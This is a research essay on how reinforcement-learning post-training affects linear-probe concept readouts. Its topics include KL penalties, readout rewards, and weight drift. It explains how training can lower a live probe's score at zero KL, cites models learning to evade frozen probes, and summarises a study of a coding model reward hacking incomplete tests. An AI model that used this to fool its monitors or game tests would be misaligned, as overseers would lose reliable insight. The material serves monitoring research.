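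Some evidence suggests that the pushes have random signs. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which representations drifted during training like a diffusing particle, with a typical displacement that grew with the square root of time. But several studies of fine-tuned language models have found pushes that keep the same direction.

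In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that generalise surprisingly far from narrow fine-tuning data. They found that in many cases the low-rank adapter had essentially learned to add one constant vector to the activations, which steered the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same kind of generalisation. Adding a constant vector v changes a linear readout with weights w by w·v on every input.

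A constant vector can also be enough for a model to learn from an ordinary reward. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train steering vectors while keeping the original weights fixed. For nearly every combination of model and data set, the gains were similar to those from training all the weights.

Researchers can sometimes predict from the training data whether training will push a concept up or down. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, to identify the fine-tuning data that would give a model a particular persona.

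The training method also affects whether training moves a model towards a particular concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter model on examples of insecure code. Low-rank adapters moved the model's activations towards a direction for a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. As the adapter's rank increased, its effect on the activations lined up less closely with that direction.

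*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against random signs. Wang, Liu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training and calculated R², the proportion of the variation that the line explains. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, while the values for supervised fine-tuning centred on about 0.4. Activations also changed along nearly straight paths.

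Their explanation is that a reward for the whole answer is a very noisy guide to each token, but the noise cancels over many steps and leaves a steady drift towards the patterns that successful answers most often share. To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning. The paths became straighter, and the median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, although too much noise reversed the effect.

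A steady drift in the weights does not have to move a particular concept, however. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared the same two kinds of training and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted several alignment-related concept directions and brought their positive and negative examples closer together, while RLVR largely preserved these concepts. Across these two sets of experiments, then, the method with the straighter path moved the concepts less. In the worked example, a perfectly straight path with a 4.4% component along the concept belongs in the middle row of the table, but a path with no such component would leave the concept where it was, however long training lasted.

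Systematic pushes may also help explain why refusal moved more than truthfulness in Du and colleagues' comparison. Training rewards the same change in every refusal example, so the pushes should add up.

### How small a weight change can be

Several findings that concepts are stable are based on how little post-training changes a model's weights. But even a very small weight change can shift a readout a lot if it is in the right direction.

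Consider one weight matrix W that turns an input x into an activation Wx, which a probe then reads as w·Wx. Adding a correction ΔW changes the readout by w·ΔWx. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this change to ‖ΔW‖|w||x|, where ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. To change the readout by δ, the correction must therefore have a norm of at least

δ / (|w||x|)

The matrix ΔW = δwxᵀ / (|w|²|x|²) achieves this minimum. It has rank one, so even the smallest low-rank adapter can represent it. It is also a multiple of wxᵀ, which is the gradient of the readout with respect to W. Plain gradient descent on the readout therefore moves W in the most efficient direction for that input.

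For example, let |w| = 1, |x| = 64 (as for an input of 4,096 numbers of size 1) and δ = 8. The smallest correction then has a norm of 8/64 = 0.125. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with entries of size 0.02 has a norm of 4,096 × 0.02, or about 82, so the correction is only about 0.15% as large. A random correction with a norm of 0.125 would typically change the readout by about 0.002, which is about 4,000 times less than δ.

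The efficient correction also changes the readout of another input x′ by δ(x·x′)/|x|², so the readouts of inputs that point in similar directions shift by similar amounts. Because transformer activations usually have a large component in common, one correction could move almost every readout the same way. This would lower a probe's scores on almost all inputs without making it much worse at ranking them.

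Moving one input's readout while leaving another's unchanged takes a larger correction. If the two inputs are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the correction can use only the part of x perpendicular to the other input, and that part has a length of about 28. The correction's smallest possible norm rises to about 0.29, or 0.35% of the matrix's norm. This is still small, but it would change how the probe ranks the two examples.

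Ordinary reinforcement learning changes weights by similar amounts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a relative change of about 0.11% in the main weight matrices of a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full training. For a 32-billion-parameter model with a low-rank adapter, the change was about 0.015% after 100 steps. No individual weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix's weights.

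The smaller of these figures does not rule out a large shift either, since many matrices can each contribute part of it. If 20 matrices each contributed a twentieth of the shift in the example, each would need to change by less than 0.01%. This assumes that their effects add up and that their input vectors are equally long.

So ordinary reinforcement learning moves weights far enough to shift a readout substantially. When the readout does not shift, the weights have moved in other directions, and training on the readout removes that protection. High cosine similarity between old and new weights is even less reassuring. In the toxicity experiment it stayed above 0.99, but a change perpendicular to the original weights could reach 14% of their norm before the similarity fell to that level, almost a hundred times the change in the example.

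### Changing the text or changing the readout

The calculations for a readout loss assume that gradients pass through the probe. Reinforcement learning can also use the readout as a plain number, which affects the weights differently.

Let θ stand for the model's weights, π(y) for the probability that it writes text y, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, J = Σπ(y)r(y), where the sum runs over all possible texts. The weights always affect π. If a probe reads the live model, they also affect r, because they produce the activations that the probe scores. The product rule gives

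∇J = Σ r∇π + Σ π∇r

Since ∇π = π∇log π, both sums can be written as averages over the texts that the model produces:

∇J = E[r∇log π] + E[∇r]

The term E[r∇log π], the text part, changes what the model writes by making high-scoring texts more likely. The term E[∇r], the activation part, changes how the model represents a text it has already written. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) proved a general version of this result for systems that combine random choices with smooth calculations. Fel and colleagues write it out for concept readouts.

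Suppose a model has two answers, A and B, and gives each half the time. The probe scores A at 3 and B at 1, so the average reward is 2. The text part can raise the average to 3 by making the model always answer A. The activation part can also raise it to 3 by raising the scores to 4 and 2 while the model still gives each answer half the time, so the average reward alone can't show which change occurred.

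The main ways of training differ in which parts they use:

| Training | Text part | Activation part |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a reward for text alone | Yes | None, because r does not depend on activations |
| Readout of the live model, used as a plain number | Yes | Left out of the update |
| Readout of the live model, with gradients through the probe | Yes, if the model writes the texts | Yes |
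| Readout of a reference copy | Yes | None, because the copy's weights are fixed |

When the training texts come from a fixed data set, a probe loss has only an activation part. The model does not affect which texts it is trained on, so making some of them more likely cannot lower the loss.

The two parts also respond differently to a shift that all readouts share. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is zero, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the text part unchanged. Only differences between rewards matter. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes how a probe can classify held-out examples accurately and still provide almost no training signal if it gives nearly the same reward to every task the model generates. The activation part does not require differences between rewards, so raising every readout by 1 counts as a full unit of progress, even though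 it does not indicate which texts are better.

The text part does not push directly along w either. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) derives the policy gradient with respect to an activation and shows that the activation affects the expected reward through the probabilities of the model's outputs. The gradient at h therefore consists of directions that change which tokens the model is likely to write. Even if the reward is a readout of the concept, the concept direction gets a large share of the gradient only if moving along it strongly affects those tokens' probabilities.

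A readout reward can therefore be diluted like any ordinary reward, but its effects should cancel less because every update favours texts that score highly on the same concept. If writing such texts requires the model to move along w, the effects will add up. How far this moves the concept depends on how the model produces the text, so it has to be measured by experiment.

The live model's activations still shift when the activation part is left out, because the text part changes the weights that produce them. But in the experiments by Fel and colleagues, letting gradients through the probe damaged the original detector much more than using its score as a plain number did.

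For a linear probe with |w| = 1, the readout of a text can change by at most the distance the text's activation moves. In a reference copy, that distance is zero. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more general form of this limit. *Drop the Act* restricts the probe further, using it only to decide whether an answer counts. If the answer's average score for performative reasoning reaches a cutoff, the answer has no effect on the update. A hard cutoff has zero slope everywhere except at the cutoff itself, so it would pass no useful gradient to the activations even if the probe read the live model.

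The live model's activations can still change when a reference copy supplies the reward. The reward in the Stanford student's fourth run had no activation term, but the updates that changed the model's writing also changed how it represented identical answers.

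## What a KL penalty holds fixed

A KL penalty acts on output probabilities, so it limits a reward based on text much more reliably than it limits one read from the live model's activations.

### The objective

With the penalty, training maximises

J = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

As before, π(y) is the live model's probability for a response y, and r is the reward. The reference copy's probability is π₀(y), and β is the weight on the penalty. The KL divergence here averages log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over whole responses instead of single tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a model that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward's errors.

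The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the per-token log ratios add up to the log ratio for the whole response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An average of 0.004 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 500-token response.

Two models that give every token the same probability in every context therefore have a KL of zero, however different their activations are.

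### A limit for rewards on text

Suppose the reward depends only on the text and lies between 0 and 1. Training changes its average by

Σ(π(y) − π₀(y)) r(y)

This sum is largest if r is 1 on every text that has become more likely and 0 on all others. It then equals the total probability that training has moved onto those texts, which is called the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this distance is at most √(KL/2). The same argument covers a fall in the reward, so

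|change in average reward| ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL of 0.02 nats per response therefore allows the average reward to change by at most √0.01 = 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is √1 = 1, which is the reward's full range, so it excludes no change. A model can get most of the way to that limit. Suppose 13.5% of the reference copy's responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. If the live model writes only the rewarded responses, in their original proportions, the KL is log(1/0.135), or about 2 nats, and the average reward rises by 0.865.

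The limit applies to the probe scores that Prasad and colleagues used as rewards, because their probes read the base model's activations and give a probability. It restricts how much the score can rise, but the rise may not reflect fewer invented facts. The limit also applies to the behaviour itself, such as the share of responses that contain a false claim, so a penalty strict enough to guarantee that a flawed reward hardly changes would also guarantee that the behaviour hardly improves.

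### Moving a readout at zero KL

A KL penalty puts no such limit on a readout of the live model. Suppose an activation is h = (2, 2), the later layers use only its first number to choose the output, and a probe computes 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂. The readout is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. If training moves the activation to (2, −1.5), the readout becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The first number is still 2, so the output probabilities are the same, the KL is zero, and the penalty does not discourage this move at any value of its coefficient β.

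Keeping the readout between 0 and 1 does not help. A logistic function turns 2.8 and 0 into 0.94 and 0.5, which is a change of 0.44 at zero KL. The derivation fails because it assumed that a given text earns the same reward before and after training. If r₀ is the reference copy's readout of a text and r is the live model's, the average changes by

Σ(π − π₀)r₀ + Σπ(r − r₀)

The KL limits the first sum, which comes from the model writing different text, but not the second, which comes from it representing the same text differently.

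A KL penalty could therefore make decoupling more likely. Changing the text always incurs some KL penalty, while changing the readout of the same text may incur none. If gradients pass through the probe, training can change the readout instead of the text.

### Freedom in real networks

The toy model has an unused direction, which makes it easy to change the readout without changing the output. In general, only the part of the probe's direction that doesn't affect the output can be used this way. The probe's weights, (0.6, 0.8), have length 1, and their component along the unused coordinate is 0.8. Lowering the readout by 2.8 takes a move of length at least 2.8, or at least 2.8/0.8 = 3.5 if the output must stay the same. If the unused component were only 0.1, the move would have to be at least 28 long, and if it were zero, no move could lower the readout without changing the output.

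Real networks read activations along many directions. In its last step, a language model compares its activation with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. GPT-2 has about 50,000 of these vectors, far more than its activations have dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem about this step. If the token vectors and the activations each span the whole space, two models with identical outputs must have last-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map. A refit linear probe would then work equally well on both. If training also leaves the token vectors unchanged, the activations must be identical, so the toy model's free direction cannot exist at this layer.

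Nearly identical outputs guarantee much less about two models' activations than identical outputs do. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map comes close to relating their activations. In their construction, activations form clusters, one for each predicted token, and the second model arranges the clusters differently. As the token vectors get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same top token, so the KL approaches zero. The clusters remain arranged differently, but this affects only the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

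In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed that a small KL does limit the change if no token's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared distance between the two models' logits is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL. If τ is one in a million, that factor is about 760 million, so the limit is useless in practice.

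They also tested the idea on synthetic images of birds. They trained a teacher to recognise both the class of bird and an attribute such as crest colour, then trained students to match the teacher's output probabilities. Students trained with a KL loss identified the class 93% of the time, slightly more than the teacher's 91%. But linear probes fitted on their activations identified the attribute 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% for guessing. When students were trained to match the teacher's logits instead, the probes identified the attribute 72% to 75% of the time.

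So a model can match another model's outputs closely in KL without a concept even being decodable from it. But these students did not start from the teacher's weights. A fine-tuned model starts out identical to its reference copy and may never move that far from it. The experiment also covered only the last layer of image models.

Probes usually read earlier layers, where the theorem does not apply. Steering experiments give a rough idea of how far activations in those layers can move along a direction without changing the outputs. Adding Du and colleagues' truthfulness direction strongly changed the models' answers, so shifting activations along it would normally increase the KL divergence on those prompts. However, training can also change the layers after the probe. If training rotates one layer's activations and adjusts the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, the outputs stay the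 same, but a frozen probe that reads the rotated activations can fail.

Training can exploit some of this freedom in practice. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models quickly learned to evade frozen probes despite a KL penalty, though the paper measured the KL on different prompts from the probe loss.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close anyway

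Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often stay near their starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL term. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost a lot.

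The forward KL on the new task, KL(π₀‖π), was the best predictor of this forgetting. It averages over the responses of the starting model, whereas the usual penalty, the reverse KL, averages over those of the model being trained. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science task to find out why reinforcement learning moved the model less. Two methods trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting model, whether or not they also used wrong answers.

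Their explanation is that each update only reweights answers the model already gives. If you keep a model's successful answers and discard the rest, the resulting distribution is the closest in KL to the original among all distributions that always succeed. Building on this, they proved that policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point. The proof needs conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, so it explains a tendency but does not guarantee it.

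This tendency may help explain the stability findings. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a measure of whether the same texts remain neighbours in activation space put similarity to the starting model at 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. But closeness in outputs is not interchangeable with closeness in activations. In the image experiment, the size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, and the relationship differed between training methods.

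The argument also assumes that each output has a fixed reward. This holds for a readout of a reference copy, at least if a cutoff turns the readout into success or failure, but not for a readout of the live model. With a live readout, the solution closest in KL would be to write exactly the same text and raise its score by changing the activations. The theorem does not show that training would find this solution, but a preference for small changes in output would no longer protect the concept.

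### When a small KL still allows a large reward

A KL penalty can fail to limit even a reward for text if that reward has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. With such a reward, a model can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL from its reference copy.

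Suppose the chance that a reference response earns more than t is 1/t³, so a reward above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion responses. If the live model earns rewards that high once in a thousand responses, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, while the KL is roughly 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. If rewards were limited to between 0 and 1, the average could change by at most 0.1 at the same KL. If the extreme rewards are errors, the model is no more useful than before, because 99.9% of its responses are unchanged.

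With light tails, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and a gain of only about 0.02. They did not conclude that the penalty is sufficient, since a reward's errors can also depend on the quality of the response. They think KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

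A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, in which a policy raises its average reward at low KL by occasionally producing text with extreme scores. For a concept readout, this works if the score comes from a reference copy of the model. It does not help when the model being trained supplies the score, because its readout can change at zero KL, without any change in its output distribution.

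Later work found problems even without extreme rewards. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards computed from a model's own certainty, which, like a live readout, change as the model changes. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, responses became much shorter during training, and a KL penalty only delayed this collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses rewards for agreeing with the most common answer among several attempts. When a KL penalty adds up over tokens, changing the few tokens of the final answer adds less to the penalty than changing the reasoning before them.

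### Current practice

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes KL penalties as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, but several recent recipes leave them out. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero because the penalty would discourage the new reasoning habits that training is meant to produce. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because the model being trained and a reference copy did not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses GRPO without a penalty or reference model.

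Other studies, including *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), keep a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference. These examples do not show which choice is more common, but neither can be assumed.

*CARE-RFT* (2026) reports that a reverse KL penalty preserved factuality and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) but reduced the gains on mathematics. One reason is that the penalty grows without limit as the reference copy's probability for a token approaches zero, so the model can hardly learn to write anything the reference copy would not have written.

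Some penalties use a reference that moves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its reference periodically, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises distance from the recent version of the model that generated the training data. In the second paper's experiments, GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without this penalty. A moving reference can steady training, but it gives little protection against gradual drift. The limit of 0.1 applies to each stage separately, so ten stages that each stay within 0.02 nats of the one before could together change an average reward by as much as 1.

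Whether the penalty holds the model in place also depends on how it is implemented. Trainers estimate the KL from sampled responses, and the simplest estimate for each token is log(π/π₀). Including this as a penalty in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. But Shah and colleagues show that adding it directly to the loss gives an average gradient of zero, because automatic differentiation ignores how the weights affect which responses the model samples. The penalty then adds noise without holding the model in place. GRPO normally puts a different estimate in the loss. This also doesn't give the gradient of the intended reverse KL, but it did keep training stable. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the version with the correct gradient performed better on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

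### Which prompts to measure

A KL penalty usually applies to the model's responses to its training prompts and does not directly restrict its responses to other prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on a new task predicted forgetting on other tasks, but they studied ordinary training, not training with rewards based on a readout.

A KL penalty measured on the prompts where behaviour should change opposes that change. If the starting model complies with harmful requests, for example, a penalty on those requests discourages it from refusing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* avoids this by measuring forward KL on harmless instruction-following exchanges and applying the probe loss to other prompts. The model can then change its answers to harmful requests without being penalised, but the penalty also provides no protection against unwanted changes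 to those answers.

The main drawback of a KL penalty is the extra computation. To penalize newly written responses, a trainer has to run the reference copy on each one. With a fixed set of texts, the trainer can compute the reference probabilities once and store them. Someone training a low-rank adapter can switch the adapter off to recover the starting model, which avoids keeping a second copy in memory.

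### Penalties on activations

A trainer can instead penalise the change in activations directly, for example by adding λ‖h − h₀‖² to the loss, where h and h₀ are the live model's and the reference copy's activations for the same token. This restricts changes that a KL penalty allows. In the toy model, the move from (2, 2) to (2, −1.5) adds 3.5²λ = 12.25λ to the loss. The activation penalty also limits changes in a linear readout of the same text, since these depend on how far the activation moves.

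The penalty discourages useful changes at that layer as well as harmful ones. If the model has to represent harmful requests differently to refuse them, the penalty opposes that change. The model may still learn to refuse through changes in later layers, but a concept readout at the penalised layer would then hardly show the change.

Penalising only the change in the readout leaves more freedom, but it allows the opposite kind of decoupling, in which the behaviour can change while the probe's score stays the same. For example, moving the toy activation from (2, 2) to (0, 3.5) keeps the readout at 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8, while the number that determines the output falls from 2 to 0.

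An activation penalty can take less compute than a KL penalty, because the reference copy only has to run as far as the penalised layer. But storing the reference values takes much more space. With 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, one layer needs about 8 kilobytes per token, while the simplest KL estimate needs only one number per token.

Matching logits lies between the two approaches. It gives more weight to unlikely tokens than KL does, and in the bird experiment it preserved much more of the concept. But it requires comparing scores for the whole vocabulary at every token, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that it may preserve noise in the scores of unlikely tokens. Their guarantee also covers only the last layer, so it would not apply to a probe on a middle layer.

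## How much training there is and how far the readout drifts

If training barely changes a model, the model will usually keep its concept directions, so findings of stability may only show that post-training was short. Whether it counts as short depends on the model and on how you measure the amount of training.

### Steps, compute, KL and weight change

Steps are the easiest measure of training to count, but they vary in how much they change the model. *CERO* (2026), which studies how to divide sampled responses among prompts, uses 256,000 responses over 500 rounds in each training run, or 512 per round. Another 500-round run with a different number of responses or a higher learning rate could change the model by a very different amount.

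Compute is a poor measure of how many times training updates the weights. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides compute into generating answers, updating the model and scoring the answers. A trainer can use more compute to generate answers without making more updates. Larger models also need more compute per token, so the same amount of compute allows fewer updates.

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or calculations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training runs chips at 15% to 35% of their peak speed and reinforcement learning at only 5% to 20%, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. If the figures are 25% and 12.5%, and a company gives each stage equal chip time, reinforcement learning takes half of the chip-hours but does a third of the calculations.

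KL divergence from the starting model and the size of the weight change measure net distance, so a model that moves away and comes back scores low on both, however long it trained. Neither reliably predicts side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting well, but *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting.

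### How long post-training runs now

Many research runs are still short. The Stanford student's sycophancy runs lasted 200 steps. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps each, by which point training had converged.

Other runs are ten or more times longer. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, trained for more than 8,000 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) includes runs of up to 12,000 updates.

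Companies publish little about how they divide their compute, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. One exception is Cursor, a coding tool company, which announced that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold from the previous version, which used the same base. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that the leading labs are concentrating on scaling this stage.

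The share may not keep growing. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a tiny model of 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But in the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises at first and then falls.

So "short" still describes research runs of a few hundred steps, but not the long public reasoning runs or, measured by compute, Composer 1.5.

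### Drift without a reward on the readout

Long training runs can move a readout even if nobody trains on it. The clearest measurement comes from Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, which tests whether a model tracks which item belongs to which name. A prompt might pair "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", add distracting text, and ask for the item that goes with "mutex". Every trial uses new random pairs, so the model has to get the answer from the prompt. A linear probe reads the activation at the last token of the question and predicts the item from 25 candidates.

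The researchers applied this test to public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it went through GRPO on a coding reward. The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every successive checkpoint, from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a refit probe's fell only to 79.2%.

The coding reward did not depend on either probe, so these losses are background drift. If a readout reward had been added to the same run and the frozen probe had lost 15 points, that loss would not be evidence that the reward had damaged the probe. Only a loss larger than the background drift would be evidence of damage. This drift probably varies between concepts, and this measurement covers one concept in one model.

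Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison does not support dividing the 15 points into 7.2 points of lost information, which refitting could not recover, and 7.8 points of rotation, which it could.

A frozen probe can fail even if the concept direction has not rotated. As in the toy model, lowering every readout by the same amount can give true statements the wrong label. Refitting the probe's constant is enough to correct this.

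A refit probe can also lose accuracy without any loss of information. For example, if true statements now lie at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and false ones at (0, 2) and (2, 0), the activation still determines the label exactly, but no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side. The information may also have moved to a layer or token that the probe does not read. Conversely, a refit probe can stay accurate after old cues for a concept are lost, if training adds new ones.

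Another of their measurements makes the refit probe's decline less certain. With ten pairs in the prompt, the model's own answers fell from 59% to 51% correct over 2,400 steps of training on code, while a refit probe showed no detectable trend. The training had made the model worse at using the pairs, even though a probe could still detect them.

Drift also depends on the kind of training. In the earlier OLMo-2-7B model, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a probe for the same task from 78.7% to 95.3%. The preference training and reinforcement learning that followed didn't change it much.

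### Internal assessments during reward hacking

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also change a readout in a few hundred steps if the concept helps the model earn reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it for the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete set. The model could cheat in three ways, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, which training did not use, showed whether the program worked.

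To track the model's judgement, the researchers kept a fixed set of honest and hacked programs. At every checkpoint, they asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and what trick could explain a pass if it didn't solve the task. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

They also recorded the activation at the last token of each question, before the model answered. For each question they computed a concept direction at step 200 from the activations for high- and low-scoring answers. They then froze the three directions and applied them to the other checkpoints. The table shows roughly when each signal appeared.

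| Ability | In activations | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program solves the task | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests would accept it | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Explaining the trick | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Since the programs stayed the same, the changes cannot come from the model writing different code. The model's assessment of identical hacks also changed. It defended 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14% by step 200, when it acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

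A direction fitted at step 200 suits the model at that step, so the activation readouts could rise partly because the activations were drifting towards their final arrangement. Refitting the directions at each checkpoint would help to check this. The answers show the same order, and they are better evidence of a real change because the judges scored them afresh each time.

The amount of training did not determine how far the readout drifted. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards. They tracked the share of a fixed set of hacks for which the answers scored at least 4 on all three questions. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but this share stayed at about 0.73. With random rewards, the share fell from 0.74 to about 0.15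 over 70 steps.

The copy trained on the complete tests had therefore stopped hacking but could still recognise hacks. When the researchers brought back the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned after 22 steps. The readout stayed stable here while the behaviour changed, even though training had never used the readout.

### Sparse updates

Some researchers have argued that models stay stable under reinforcement learning because it changes few of their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models before and after training with seven algorithms, including GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The main cause seemed to be training on text that the model was already likely to write. A KL penalty made little difference. In one comparison, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without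 it.

Zhu and colleagues objected that this count treats any change below a fixed size as no change. A fixed cutoff is unreliable because the smallest change a 16-bit format can store depends on the size of the weight. Using a threshold that scales with each weight, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Trainers usually keep a precise copy of the weights but run the model with a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format. Rounding hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same between training steps, although about 99% of the gradients are non-zero. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model under five forms of reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision,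 the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

The hidden changes accumulate in the precise copy. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 to cross the threshold. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, a weight that moves by that amount each step crosses it after about 26 steps in the same direction, or typically closer to 700 if the steps have random signs. A weight can therefore look unchanged early in a run while it moves steadily towards a visible change.

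Evidence on whether longer training changes more weights is mixed. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point. The two long runs left 36% and 38% of weights unchanged, and the three shorter runs left 46% to 54%, but the runs also used different data. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run in which the unchanged share fell and then levelled off near 80%. They counted 86% of weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained over 20 times longer. But the number of changed weights can level off while those weights keep moving.

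### Does a small weight change keep a readout stable?

Sparse weight updates can still move activations in almost any direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank, so they were not confined to a few directions.

Zhu and colleagues offer a different reason to expect stability. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Reinforcement learning left these values almost unchanged and rotated the leading directions only slightly. But singular values don't determine where the directions point. Rotating the toy model's activations by 90 degrees turns (3, 2) into (−2, 3) and lowers the readout, 2x + y − 5.5, from 2.5 to −6.5, without changing any singular value of the matrix that produces the activations. *ISO* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning reuses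 the base model's singular values while changing the directions that go with them.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the most direct test. Duan fitted linear probes on two instruction-tuned models, froze the probes, and applied them after the models were either fine-tuned with low-rank adapters or quantised (stored with less precise weights). The probes covered harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that sound similar.

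Rank-16 adapters lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update, compared with 1.9% for quantisation. Fine-tuning also lowered AUROC below 0.70 in 14% of the combinations, while quantisation did so in none.

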